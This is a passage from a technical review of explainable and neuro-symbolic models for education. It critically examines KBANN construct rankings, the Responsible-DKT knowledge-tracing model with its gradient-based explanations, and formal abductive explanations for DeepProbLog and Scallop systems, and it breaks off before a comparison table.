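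Hooshyar and colleagues give two reasons for this: SHAP may misrepresent the network, and different types of model learn in different ways. They regard the KBANN's explanation as more complete because it draws on all four constructs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), which examines why equally accurate models of different types disagree about which inputs matter, supports the second reason. It adds that what a person would need to change to get a better result also depends on the type of model.

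That argument applies to the KBANN as much as to the others. Its accuracy on this task was 66 per cent, one point below rule induction and the Bayesian network, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer its account. The breadth of the account isn't much evidence for it either, because the rules gave each construct a heavily weighted link to the result before training began. A network that used all four constructs after training may have kept the links the experts put there.

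### When constructs and inputs disagree

Retraining can't explain differences between the levels of a single network. For factual knowledge with the pass mark at the mean, learnt knowledge ranks first among the constructs. But six of the ten most important inputs belong to motivation or metacognition, and Hooshyar and colleagues describe these as the strongest predictors. A teacher who read only the coarse explanation would get a different idea of what matters than one who read only the fine explanation.

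Both rankings can be accurate, because an input can affect the result through a construct other than the one it is meant to measure. Growth mindset (the belief that ability can improve) and a child's choice to continue the calculations after time is up are both motivational measures, but in the trained network they contribute substantially to the "learnt knowledge" unit. So does the value a child places on rehearsal, which is a metacognitive measure.

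Suppose, for illustration, that growth mindset has a weight of 1 in both "motivation" and "learnt knowledge", and that these constructs have weights of 0.5 and 2 in the final sum. If the units simply add up their inputs, mindset has a total influence of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. A reader would count all of this as motivation in a ranking of inputs, although four fifths of it counts as learnt knowledge in a ranking of constructs.

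Six out of ten is also only slightly more than would be expected if the inputs were ranked evenly. By a count from the paper's description of the measures, 12 of the 23 inputs belong to motivation or metacognition, which would put about five of them in the top ten.

The levels differ again for conceptual knowledge in the lowest quarter. The five most important inputs are scientific thinking, attention, heterogeneous thinking (the variety of ways a child sorts a set of photos), growth mindset and self-evaluation. The first three belong to cognition, which ranks only third among the constructs, and none of the five belongs to learnt knowledge, which ranks first. Self-evaluation is among the five even though its construct, metacognition, has one of the lowest weights.

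For factual knowledge in the lowest quarter, the two levels agree well. Cognition is the leading construct, and four of the top five inputs are cognitive. A coarse explanation from this design can therefore match the finer one, but a reader needs to see both to know whether it does. Printing the share of each construct's value that comes from its own measures would help. A teacher could then see whether "learnt knowledge" mostly reflects what a child remembered.

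All these rankings describe the model as a whole. The paper's explanations of individual pupils use SHAP on the plain network. For one pupil that the network correctly classed as a high performer, gender added 0.13 to the predicted probability, valuing rehearsal added 0.10 and autonomous motivation added 0.08. To explain the KBANN's prediction for the same pupil, someone would have to calculate the value of each construct from that pupil's answers. Until then, it is unknown whether the levels agree about a particular pupil, and the answer could vary between pupils.

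### Naming a unit after training

The extra unit had the lowest weight in the model of factual knowledge with the pass mark at the mean. Hooshyar and colleagues found that the inputs contributing most to it were attention, heterogeneous thinking, scientific thinking, the first memory task, identifying important information in a text, text comprehension, and valuing effective reading strategies. They called the unit "thinking level and information processing".

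This label is more helpful to a reader than "head1", and it improves on AutoThinking, where the top-level rule listed the extra units only as numbered heads. It describes the inputs fairly. But the team goes further and presents the unit as a newly identified latent variable, an underlying trait that no test measures directly. They call it a significant contributor to pupils' mathematics learning. That claim is hard to reconcile with the unit's position at the bottom of the ranking.

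Five of the seven inputs on that list also belong to "cognition", which has only seven measures. The extra unit may therefore be largely a second cognition unit. The method does not prevent an extra unit from duplicating a construct the experts have already defined. The overlap also casts doubt on the coarse ranking. Cognition came last of the four constructs in this model, but part of its influence may have gone through the extra unit, and the two together might have ranked higher.

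Attention, scientific thinking and heterogeneous thinking again contribute strongly to the extra unit in both models for the lowest quarter, which is some evidence that the same mixture recurs. But these networks share most of their data, and in the conceptual model gender also contributes strongly. The researchers respond by widening their description to include "individual differences in conceptual processing", but a description that can be widened to fit each new set of weights is hard to prove wrong.

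Someone could test the name by fixing it in advance and then predicting what the unit should do. If the unit represents a level of thinking, its values should rise with scores on a reasoning test that was not in the model's data, and more closely than with, say, a measure of reading. A similar unit should also appear in a network retrained on other pupils.

### Gender inside the constructs

Hooshyar and colleagues criticise logistic regression and the plain neural network for relying on gender, and contrast them with the KBANN, which uses motivation, cognition and metacognition. According to SHAP, being a boy pushed the plain network's predictions towards high performance.

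The symbolic models used gender too. One rule in the rule-induction model for factual knowledge applies only to boys, and four rules in the model for conceptual knowledge include gender. In all of them, being a boy counts towards a high prediction or being a girl counts towards a low one.

The KBANN also uses gender. In its model of conceptual knowledge for the lowest quarter, gender is among the inputs that influence "learnt knowledge", the construct with the largest weight. The team also lists it first among the main contributors to the extra unit. Gender is outside the top five inputs overall, so the KBANN may depend on it less than the plain network does. The paper does not give the direction of the effect in its discussion of these units.

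A coarse explanation can make this kind of influence harder to notice. With SHAP, a parent sees "gender" at the top of the chart and can object. With the KBANN, the same parent might read that their daughter has a low level of learnt knowledge, without seeing that part of that value comes from her gender. The fine explanation would show this to anyone who checked it.

The model's structure allows a direct check. The team could switch the recorded gender of each test pupil, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many predictions and construct values change. The team could also retrain the network with the links from gender to the constructs fixed at zero. If accuracy held up, there would be little reason to keep gender in a model that schools might use.

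### Revising theory from the weights

Frameworks of self-regulated learning include metacognition and motivation as important factors, but seldom specify how much they matter or which measures within each construct matter most. Hooshyar and colleagues argue that the KBANN's weights can fill this gap in educational theory in terms theorists already use, because the network starts from the theory's own constructs. They highlight, for example, growth mindset within motivation, and text comprehension and the second memory task within learnt knowledge. Theorists can also use the network to find possible links that the rules left out, such as the one from valuing rehearsal to learnt knowledge.

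This is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses. An unstructured ranking of 23 inputs would give a psychologist less to work with. The mathematics test also came four years after the grade 3 measures, so its result can't have influenced them, though family background or earlier ability could have influenced both.

The team also counts the match between the trained constructs and the original framework as a strength. Much of that match is built in, since attention was heavily linked to cognition before training began. A useful control would be to assign the measures to the constructs at random, retrain the network and compare the results. If the shuffled version predicted just as well and its constructs also kept their assigned measures, the weights would provide little evidence about whether the theory groups the measures correctly.

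In their position paper, Hooshyar and colleagues warn that using AI to discover patterns without systematic benchmarking can lead to unreliable conclusions. Their comparison of seven models benchmarks the predictions but not the explanations. In the limitations section, they call for other datasets and tasks, other ways of injecting knowledge, and a wider range of models. They also propose evaluating interpretability with teachers, who had supervised the grade 3 tests but did not assess the explanations. The section does not mention repeated training runs.

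*SRL Components Predicting Math Results in Estonian Middle School* partly supports some of these findings. It also found that attention, scientific thinking and identifying key information predict both kinds of mathematical knowledge. It used a different type of model, but its pupils come from the same country, and the two studies may share measures or even participants. The results differ on self-efficacy, a child's confidence of success. Self-efficacy was the consistent motivational predictor in that study, the larger of the two, but it ranked among the weaker parts of motivation in the KBANN for conceptual knowledge.

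The order of the constructs, the leading role of growth mindset and the existence of a separate "thinking level" all need replication before anyone uses them to revise a theory or a lesson plan. The group has new data that could help. According to Research in Estonia's *Tallinn University researchers developing student-friendly AI algorithm* (2026), nearly 700 eighth-graders have used three versions of a digital mathematics textbook. The researchers will train a model on records of the pupils' behaviour and on the pupils' self-assessments of their goals, emotions and motivation, and plan to test it in schools over the next two years. Because these measures differ from the grade 3 tests, the new model can't reproduce the old ranking exactly, but it could show whether the broad constructs keep their order if the team trains it more than once.

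## How can a prediction be explained when it changes with every answer a pupil gives?

The KBANN studies made one prediction per pupil from a fixed set of measures. A tutoring program needs a new prediction after every answer so that it can choose the next exercise. Knowledge tracing is the task of predicting, from a pupil's answers so far, whether they will get the next question right. An explanation has to show which answers changed the prediction, whether the pupil has given three or three hundred.

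### How a network keeps track of a pupil

The older method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from the 1990s and treats each skill separately. A pupil has either mastered a skill or not, and every answer changes the estimated probability of mastery. *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing* (2024) classifies these models as transparent because their parameters explain them. This transparency comes with a crude model of learning, in which pupils never forget and no skill depends on another.

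Deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which Chris Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a recurrent neural network instead. After each answer, the network updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarises everything the pupil has done so far:

```
new state  = tanh(A × latest answer + B × previous state + c)
prediction = sigmoid(D × new state + e)
```

The network learns A, B, c, D and e in training. The sigmoid is the smooth step from 0 to 1 that KBANN units also use, and tanh is a similar step from −1 to 1. DKT usually predicts better than the Bayesian method, but *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) points out that nobody can read a pupil's level of mastery from the hidden state.

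*Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization* (Yeung and Yeung, 2018) found that DKT's predictions sometimes move the wrong way. When one pupil got a question on ordering decimals wrong, the predicted chance of success at that skill went up. The paper traces this to the training objective, which scores only the prediction for the next question. If pupils often go straight from ordering decimals to ordering fractions, and those who fail the first also fail the second, the network learns to lower its estimate for fractions after a wrong answer on decimals, but it is not trained to lower its estimate for decimals.

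Yeung and Yeung counted pupils' answers to check whether the network had learned that decimals are a prerequisite for fractions, which could justify its predictions. Pupils who got a decimals question wrong also got the following fractions question wrong 82 per cent of the time. The figure was 80 per cent when fractions came first, so neither skill looked like a prerequisite for the other. To correct the predictions, Yeung and Yeung added penalties to the training objective for contradicting the answer just given and for large jumps between predictions.

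### Rules that unfold into a network

In April 2026, Hooshyar and colleagues presented Responsible-DKT, a lifted relational neural network that uses rules to address the same fault. *Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (Šourek, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2015) developed this design for data whose size and structure vary from case to case. Lifted rules contain variables and can apply any number of times, whereas a KBANN network has a fixed size because its rules refer to particular inputs, such as debugging.

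In Responsible-DKT, each answer becomes a few facts. A wrong answer to quiz 954, on fractions, at step 3 would look roughly like this:

```
skill_input(3, fractions).
quiz_input(3, quiz_954).
correct_input(3, wrong).
next(3, 4).
```

The general rules include these, where T stands for any step and X for any quiz or skill:

```
correct(T, X) :- mastered(X, T).
correct(T, X) :- not_mastered(X, T).
correct(T, X) :- avg_embed(X, T).
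```

A procedure called grounding replaces the variables in the rules with every combination that the pupil's facts support, and turns the result into a network. Each fact, applied rule and conclusion gets its own node. If a rule reaches the same conclusion in several ways, another node combines them, for example by averaging. The network grows with the number of answers a pupil has given. All copies of a rule share the same weights, so what the model learns from one pupil carries over to the others.

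Three paths lead to each prediction. The recurrent path works like ordinary DKT. It converts the skill, the quiz and the correctness of each answer into embeddings, which are lists of 16 learned numbers, and feeds their combination through two recurrent layers. The averaging path takes the mean of these combined embeddings over the pupil's earlier answers on the same quiz or skill. The third path contains the teaching rules, which label a pupil "mastered" after two correct answers in a row and "not mastered" after three wrong answers. A final node combines the paths and applies a sigmoid.

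The rule for "not mastered" concludes that the next answer will be correct, which is odd as logic and makes sense only as arithmetic. Šourek and colleagues give an example in which stress, obesity and exercise all appear in rules for high blood pressure, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. Rules with the same conclusion then act like a logistic regression, and the sign of each weight determines whether its condition counts for or against the conclusion. In Responsible-DKT these weights are learnable, and nothing in the published design forces the weight for "not mastered" to be negative. Hooshyar and colleagues note that a designer could fix the weights instead.

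The two named states have an advantage over KBANN constructs because training can't change the conditions under which they apply. A teacher could check them by counting answers. However, their names overstate the evidence. Hooshyar and colleagues cite research suggesting that pupils typically need about seven practice opportunities to master a skill, but chose lower thresholds because many of their pupils had short practice histories.

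### How well it predicts

The data come from Opiq, a digital learning platform that schools across Estonia use. They cover 21,471 answers by 167 sixth-graders to 1,058 quizzes on 13 mathematical skills in September 2021. After removing pupils with only one answer, the team trained the models on 105 pupils, used 15 to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 30. An answer counted as correct if its score was at least 37, the boundary of the lowest quarter. A pupil can therefore be labelled "mastered" with two scores just above that boundary.

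The comparison includes a standard DKT network and a "base" version of the new model without the rules. The results are for the longest histories, which the team capped at 475 answers. The first two columns are for models trained on all 105 training pupils.

| Model | AUC | Wrong answers found | Inconsistent updates | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-DKT | 0.89 | 58% | 36% | 0.17 |
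| Base version | 0.78 | 53% | 44% | 0.11 |
| Standard DKT | 0.80 | 49% | 44% | 0.13 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Responsible-DKT reached its best AUC, 0.90, when trained on half of the pupils. Its AUC was 7 to 13 points higher than standard DKT's in all twelve combinations of history length and amount of training data that the team tried. This is much stronger evidence of better prediction than the one-player gap in AutoThinking. However, all twelve comparisons used the same 30 pupils, so it is unclear how large the gap would be in other classes.

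The advantage is less clear when data are scarce, although Hooshyar and colleagues see a particular benefit there. With a tenth of the training data and histories of ten answers, Responsible-DKT had a higher AUC than standard DKT (0.80 against 0.73). But it correctly predicted only 18 per cent of the wrong answers, while standard DKT predicted 47 per cent and was more accurate overall (84 per cent against 78). Responsible-DKT ranked the answers better but seldom predicted a chance of success below one half, so a different cut-off might have reversed this result.

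Hooshyar and colleagues also compare errors early, midway and late in each history, since an early mistake could send a pupil to the wrong exercises. For histories of ten answers, the published percentages correspond to 74 early, 77 middle and 81 late predictions. Responsible-DKT got 13, 8 and 15 of these wrong, and standard DKT got 17, 13 and 13 wrong. Responsible-DKT's early advantage is therefore four predictions, and standard DKT did slightly better late in the histories.

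### Do the predictions move in the right direction?

An update is inconsistent if the predicted probability moves against the pupil's answer, for example by rising after a wrong one. The rules in Responsible-DKT made such updates less common. Depending on the length of the histories, 36 to 41 per cent of its updates were inconsistent, compared with 44 to 46 per cent for standard DKT. If predictions moved at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

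Some of these updates may be sensible. The model predicts success on a particular quiz, but the measure compares successive attempts at the same skill. A pupil who answers an easy quiz correctly and then faces a hard one should get a lower prediction. The description also leaves unclear whether the measure compares an update with the answer before it or the answer after it. If it uses the answer after, it would partly measure accuracy. A comparison with Yeung and Yeung's version of DKT, which they designed to correct this fault, would have helped, but the study includes only the standard network.

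Volatility is the average change in predicted probability between successive attempts at the same skill. It was 0.17 to 0.18 for Responsible-DKT and 0.12 to 0.14 for standard DKT. Yeung and Yeung consider large swings a fault because knowledge should change gradually. Hooshyar and colleagues interpret the higher volatility as a decisive response to evidence such as repeated errors. Their model's lower rate of inconsistent updates gives this view some support, but a model can be more responsive and still too volatile. Deciding between these views would require testing whether the large jumps in particular make later predictions more accurate.

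The study uses one pupil's attempts at adding and subtracting fractions to illustrate how the model responds to each answer. Responsible-DKT's prediction rises to 0.71 after a correct answer at the sixth step and drops sharply after further errors. For this illustration, the team made the rules apply after a single answer and fixed their weights by hand. The example shows that a designer can control the model through its rules, but not how the rules work after ordinary training.

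### Which addition made the difference?

Hooshyar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the teaching rules because the base version, which lacks them, did about as well as standard DKT. This comparison is an ablation, a test in which researchers remove part of a model to see what it contributes. It improves on the two KBANN studies, neither of which had a control that isolated the rules in this way.

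The team may, however, have removed more than the teaching rules. The base version is described as keeping the encoding of the facts, the embeddings, the recurrent layers and the final sigmoid, with no mention of the averaging path. Elsewhere, the study counts that path among the symbolic rules, and the base version has no symbolic rules. The ablation therefore probably removed the averaging path along with "mastered" and "not mastered".

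In that case, the averaging path could account for much of the gain. The average of a pupil's earlier answers on a skill partly reflects how many were correct, and performance factors analysis, an older knowledge-tracing method, already predicts from counts of past successes and failures. A small recurrent network may have trouble keeping such a count in its hidden state, so a direct summary would help it even without a rule about mastery. Training two more versions, one with only the averaging path and one with only the teaching rules, would separate these effects.

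### From the rules down to the graph

The coarsest explanation ranks the rules. These figures are averages over all the cases in which each rule applied:

| Rule | Activation | Gradient | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging path | 1.99 | 0.0008 | 284 |
| Mastered | 1.67 | 0.0004 | 219 |
| Not mastered | 1.86 | 0.0016 | 49 |

Activation is the absolute value of the rule node's output. The gradient is the effect of a tiny change in that output, also taken as an absolute value, and the count is how many times the rule appears in the graphs. Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the averaging path and is especially sensitive to repeated errors.

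The averaging path has the highest activation and the highest count, but its inputs are learned embeddings whose 16 numbers have no stated meaning. A teacher who asks why the model expects a pupil to fail would learn that the prediction depends mostly on an average of these numbers. In AutoThinking, too, no expert had defined the units with the most weight in the prediction.

The ranking also leaves out the recurrent path, so it can't establish what the model as a whole relies on. A rule's activation may also differ from its contribution to the prediction. *Beyond Graph Neural Networks with Lifted Relational Neural Networks* (Sourek, Zelezny and Kuzelka, 2020) describes the later version of the framework, in which the model can apply a weight before or after the rule node produces its output. If it applies the weight afterwards, a highly active rule with a tiny weight contributes little to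 the prediction. Because the table ignores signs, a reader can't tell whether training gave "not mastered" the negative effect its name implies.

One level down, the explanation ranks skills and quizzes. For histories of ten answers, the most influential skill is the basics of fractions, followed by adding and subtracting fractions, while most of the 13 skills have little influence. Hooshyar and colleagues infer that performance on fractions is central to how the model assesses knowledge. However, these scores aggregate gradients over all pupils. If the team summed them without dividing by the number of answers, a skill that many pupils practised would rank high simply because it came up often.

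The next level gives a score to each of a pupil's earlier answers. In the published example, a pupil works through ten quizzes on adding and subtracting fractions. For the fifth answer, the model correctly predicts a failure, and all the earlier answers count towards that prediction, the first and third most strongly. For the tenth, the model wrongly predicts a failure, even though the scores of most earlier answers point towards success.

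In both cases, the most recent answer has the least influence, which is surprising because it would seem to be the best evidence of what a pupil knows now. A double delay in the published equations may be the cause. The hidden state takes in the previous step's answer, and the prediction then uses the previous step's hidden state. Taken literally, this means the latest answer arrives too late to affect the next prediction through the recurrent path, although it could still do so through the other two paths. The printed graph has only one delay, so the equations may contain a mistake. Anyone who relies on the scores should check the program code, which would settle the question.

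The full computation graph is the most detailed level of explanation. The printed example follows a prediction for quiz 954 from a single earlier answer, and a reader can trace all three paths through it. To make it legible, the team reduced each embedding from 16 numbers to one, used one recurrent layer instead of two, and made the rules apply after one answer. The example illustrates the design well, but it doesn't show the model that produced the results. The median pupil had 46 answers. With three embeddings of 16 numbers for each answer, that pupil's graph would have 2,208 numbers entering it before the recurrent layers. A reader could inspect each step, but few people could follow the whole calculation.

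### What the gradients measure

The scores for individual answers come from gradient times input, a post-hoc method, although Hooshyar and colleagues describe the model as intrinsically interpretable and say that it needs no post-hoc methods such as SHAP or LIME. Gradient times input multiplies each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly, and treats the product as the input's contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) include gradient methods alongside SHAP and LIME in their survey of post-hoc attribution, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They add that such scores describe causes only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

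The method works on any network with computable gradients, including standard DKT. Hooshyar and colleagues did not apply it to standard DKT, arguing that the model's reasoning is hidden and a comparison would be less meaningful. But calculating the same scores for both models would have shown whether the symbolic structure improves this level of explanation.

A weakness of the method is that it measures only the effect of very small changes. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) discusses cases like a network that doubles its input and caps the result at 1. An input of 1 is doubled to 2, so the output is 1. A slight change in the input leaves the output at 1, so the gradient and the score are both zero. Yet setting the input to zero would reduce the output to zero. The tanh and sigmoid functions in Responsible-DKT also flatten out at the extremes. If a pupil has a long run of correct answers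 and the prediction is close to 1, each of those answers may get a score near zero.

Because the scores describe slopes, they also need not add up to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey use "completeness" to mean that the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and a stated reference value. Gradient times input does not guarantee completeness, which may be why the scores for the tenth answer and the prediction pointed in opposite directions.

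Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, tested the method on recurrent networks built by hand, for which the right explanation was known. It worked for a network that counted letters. For a second network, which detected certain pairs of letters in a string, it gave a score only to the last letter, even when an earlier one was just as necessary. Hao then deleted letters in the order of their scores until no such pair was left. On average, this meant deleting 96 per cent of the string, the same as when letters were deleted at random, while the best possible order required deleting 43 per cent. For a third network, which matched brackets, all the scores were zero. A trained network may behave better than these deliberately extreme cases, but a researcher can't tell from the scores alone.

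In Responsible-DKT, a pupil's answers also determine which rules appear in the graph. A third wrong answer, for example, adds the "not mastered" rule. A gradient measures the effect of small changes to the numbers in an existing graph, so it can't show when one more error would add a rule or one fewer would remove it, which is when the teaching rules matter most.

The gradients in the rule table raise a different problem. Hooshyar and colleagues calculated them with respect to the loss, which is the training error, and not with respect to the prediction. For the loss function they used, the chain rule gives:

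```
gradient of loss = (prediction - actual answer)
                   × effect of the rule on the score before the sigmoid
```

The model's error is the difference between its prediction and the pupil's actual answer, which is scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A rule gets a larger gradient when this error is larger, even if its effect on the prediction is the same. Suppose two rules affect the prediction equally. One applies when the model predicts 0.9 and the pupil answers correctly, so the error is 0.1. The other applies when the model predicts 0.6 and the pupil answers incorrectly, so the error is 0.6. The second rule's gradient is six times as large.

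In the table, the gradient for "not mastered" is four times that for "mastered". This could mean that repeated errors have a stronger effect on predictions, as Hooshyar and colleagues conclude, or equally that the model is less accurate for pupils who make repeated errors. The second reading is plausible because all the models in the study did worse on wrong answers than on correct ones. Hooshyar and colleagues offer the finding as an example of how such models can test assumptions about teaching. For it to serve as one, they would first have to recalculate the gradients with respect to the prediction, or switch the rule off and measure the change.

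### What is built in

The model has a built-in explanation that is simpler than the published ones. Hooshyar and colleagues stress that every path is explicit, with weights that one can identify, inspect and constrain. If the final node adds up the paths, as in the framework's usual form, each path's share of the score before the sigmoid is an exact part of the calculation, so no gradient is needed to find it.

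Suppose the recurrent path adds 0.9 for one pupil, the averaging path −1.4 and the "not mastered" rule −0.5. The total is −1.0, which the sigmoid converts to a 27 per cent chance of a correct answer. Without the rule, the total would be −0.5 and the chance 38 per cent. A teacher could read this as "the pupil's last three errors lowered the estimate by 11 points" and check those errors in the pupil's record. The contributions of the other two paths would be just as exact, but how those paths produced them would be as hard to interpret as in any other network.

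*EduRiskX* (2026), a system that predicts which students in online higher education are at risk, takes a more modular approach to the same problem. It keeps a neural predictor and a set of rules separate, and a logistic regression learns how much weight to give each. The rules explain the risk in terms of behaviour that a teacher can observe, but they explain only their own share of it, because the neural predictor also affects the final result. In a talk on five Estonian case studies, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) argued for integrating the two parts more tightly to make models more transparent. For a coarse explanation, the two designs differ less than this suggests, because both end by weighing readable rules against a network that is hard to read.

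No one has tested the rule ranking or the scores for individual answers by changing an answer and comparing the effect with the explanation. Researchers have done something similar for plain DKT. *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs. In the paper's worked example, a pupil had answered seven questions and was about to attempt a subtraction. The two latest answers, both correct and on subtraction, scored highest, at 0.50 and 0.58. An earlier wrong answer on subtraction scored −0.20, and questions on the area of a rectangle scored close to zero.

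Lu and colleagues checked such scores on 48,673 sequences of 15 answers. In most of the sequences that the model predicted correctly, at least 90 per cent of the scores had the expected sign, positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones. This is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness, because Yeung and Yeung had shown that DKT sometimes raises its estimate after a wrong answer, and a faithful explanation would have to reflect that. In a second, more demanding check, Lu and colleagues deleted answers in the order of their scores and ran the model again. Accuracy fell on the sequences it had originally predicted correctly and rose on those it had predicted wrongly, as it should if the scores identify the answers that drive the predictions. They describe this as partial validation.

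The same test would be easy to run on Responsible-DKT, because its graphs are generated from facts. Changing "wrong" to "right" in one fact and grounding the rules again would produce a new prediction that includes the effect of any rule that appeared or disappeared. Comparing the changes in prediction with the published scores for the 30 test pupils would show whether the scores identify the answers that matter, and whether the latest answer has so little effect.

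## Can each level of an explanation be proved correct?

A proof can cover every set of answers a pupil could have given, whereas changing one answer and rerunning the model tests the explanation against only one alternative. Such proofs are easier to find when a network only recognises the parts of an input and a logic program computes the output from them, because the program already follows explicit rules.

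### A network that reads and a program that decides

DeepProbLog is a programming language for systems of this kind. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, built it by adding one element to an existing language for probabilistic rules. The new element is the neural predicate, a statement whose probability comes from a network. For the exercise of adding two handwritten digits, the program needs one rule:

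```
addition(ImageX, ImageY, Z) :-
    digit(ImageX, X), digit(ImageY, Y), Z is X + Y.
```

The network provides "digit", a probability for each of the ten digits an image might show, and the rule adds the digits. The training data label each pair of images only with the sum of its digits, so the network learns to recognize digits through the rule.

To answer a question, DeepProbLog considers every combination of readings and adds up the probabilities of those that lead to a given answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the network is unsure about both images and gives each a 40 per cent chance of being a 0, 30 per cent of being a 1 and 30 per cent of being a 2:

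| Sum | Combinations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0+0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0+1, 1+0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0+2, 1+1, 2+0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1+2, 2+1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2+2 | 0.09 |

The most probable sum is 2, although the likeliest reading of each image is 0.

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes a faster language with the same division of labour. One example is a maze on a five-by-five grid. A network estimates whether each cell contains the player, the flag or a ghost, and a short program then searches for a route to the flag that avoids the ghosts. After 50 training games, the system reached the flag in 99.4 per cent of test games. A purely neural player reached it in 84.9 per cent after 50,000 training games. The comparison favours Scallop because its program contains the rules of the game, which the neural player had to learn.

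### What a proof trace shows

Each combination in the table is a proof, a set of readings from which the answer follows by the rules. The trace of a proof is the built-in explanation of such a system. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), which concerns systems that auditors must check, calls a symbolic trace "faithful by construction". A trace is faithful to the step it records, but a single trace may give only part of the reason for an answer. In the example, the answer 2 has three proofs, and none contributes more than 0.12 of the total of 0.33.

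The number of proofs grows quickly. Four digits can add up to 18 in 670 ways, more than anyone would read. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) points out that the list of proofs can grow exponentially, and that calculating an exact probability from it is also hard. In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepProbLog took about six hours for one pass through the training data for sums of two digits, and 40 days to process 4,000 examples for sums of four digits.

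Scallop can save time by keeping only the *k* most probable proofs. With *k* set to 3, a pass through the two-digit data took 72 seconds, and Li and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. But keeping fewer proofs can change the answer. If *k* is 1 in the example above, the sum 0 keeps its probability of 0.16 while the sum 2 drops to 0.12, so the system answers 0. The trace "0+0" is then a complete account of what the system computed, but the computation was less exact because it left out the other proofs of the sum 2.

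A trace may also explain something other than what a person wants to know. Suppose the shortest route a player can take through a maze has five steps. A trace that lists the cells along that route proves that five steps are enough, but it doesn't explain why the player can't finish sooner. The reason is that ghosts block the shorter routes, and they don't appear in the trace because they aren't on the route it lists.

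### Features that guarantee an answer

An abductive explanation addresses the question of why the answer could not have been different. It is a minimal set of features that guarantees the answer whatever the other features are. The features can be pixels, digits or constructs. If a system gives the answer *c* for an input *v*, a set of features *S* is sufficient when:

```
for every input x:
  if x_i = v_i for all i in S, then answer(x) = c
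```

The set is minimal if the guarantee fails as soon as anyone removes a feature from it.

The AutoThinking rules are a small example, if each unit is either on or off. For a player who switches on all five units in the final sum, the unnamed units 2 and 3 are an abductive explanation of the high prediction, because they are enough by themselves. Unit 2 with "concepts" and "skills" is another explanation, and it is also minimal because no two of the three are enough, but it isn't the smallest. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls an explanation "subset-minimal" if nothing can be removed from it and "cardinally-minimal" if it is the smallest.

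A program can find a subset-minimal explanation by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one by one, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes. At each step, a verifier searches for an input that keeps the values of the remaining features but gets a different answer. If none exists, the program can remove the feature. The order of removal determines which of several possible explanations the program finds.

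A local version of the guarantee covers only inputs close to the original:

```
for every input x with distance(x, v) ≤ ε:
  if x_i = v_i for all i in S, then answer(x) = c
```

Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and distance means the largest change in any single pixel. With ε = 0.3, a black pixel can become dark grey but not white. With ε = 1, any change is possible, so the local guarantee covers every possible image.

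### From the answer back to the pixels

Sushmita Paul and colleagues at Monash University apply this definition twice in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, working backwards from the answer. They first look for the symbols that force the program's decision. Then, for each of those symbols, they look for the pixels that force the network to recognize it. They leave the other images out of the explanation.

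In one of their examples, the system compares two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and correctly answers that the first is not greater. The leading digits are enough to guarantee this answer. A left number that starts with 0 is at most 011, which is 3, and a right number that starts with 1 is at least 100, which is 4. Both digits are necessary, because the left number could be as high as 7 if only the right digit were fixed, and the right number could be as low as 0 if only the left digit were fixed.

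Paul and colleagues find such sets with a solver, a program that checks whether a list of conditions can all be true together. They give it the opposite of the actual answer, here that the left number is greater, and add the six digits as removable conditions. These conditions contradict each other, and the smallest group of digits that still produces a contradiction is the explanation.

This example has four other subset-minimal explanations, each with three digits. One consists of the three zeros on the left, which make the left number 0, so it cannot be greater than the right number. Many people would find this reason more natural than the one about leading digits. The solver returns the leading digits only because there are fewer of them, so which explanation counts as the formal one depends partly on the criterion the designer chose.

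In the second stage, a verifier called Marabou examines the images of the two leading digits separately. It finds a set of pixels in one image that guarantees a reading of 0 and a set in the other that guarantees a reading of 1. As long as these pixels stay the same, the system will answer no, even if all the remaining pixels in the six images change.

### When the combined explanation is minimal

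Paul and colleagues state that if each part of the explanation is subset-minimal, the combined set of pixels is too. This requires the inputs to be independent and the network to read each image separately. Many educational models do not meet this condition. In AutoThinking, every input feeds every construct, so a set of inputs that forces one unit on would overlap with the set for another. The combined set would still guarantee the prediction but might contain unnecessary inputs. In Responsible-DKT, the recurrent path mixes all of a pupil's earlier answers in one hidden state, so there are no separate readings to explain.

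Even with independent inputs, the result can fail when a symbol has more than two possible values. Suppose a program checks whether a digit is even and the network reads a 4. The second stage has to find pixels that rule out all nine other digits, including 8. But 8 is also even, so the pixels that separate a 4 from an 8 are unnecessary for the answer. Binary digits avoid this problem, because an image that the network doesn't read as 0 must be read as 1. The maze may still have it, because it has four kinds of cell. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be larger than it needs to be.

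### How the method performed

Paul and colleagues tested the method with Scallop programs on three kinds of task: comparing two binary numbers, checking whether a string of binary digits matches a pattern, and finding the length of the shortest route through a maze. The networks that read the digits had only two hidden layers of ten units each. The complete systems were 99.5 to 100 per cent accurate on test data, while far larger, purely neural models scored between 89 and 99 per cent.

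The team compared the full and local guarantees with three uses of SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The first kept the two stages and replaced only the verifier with SHAP. The other two applied SHAP to the whole Scallop system and to the purely neural model. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation and the average time to compute it.

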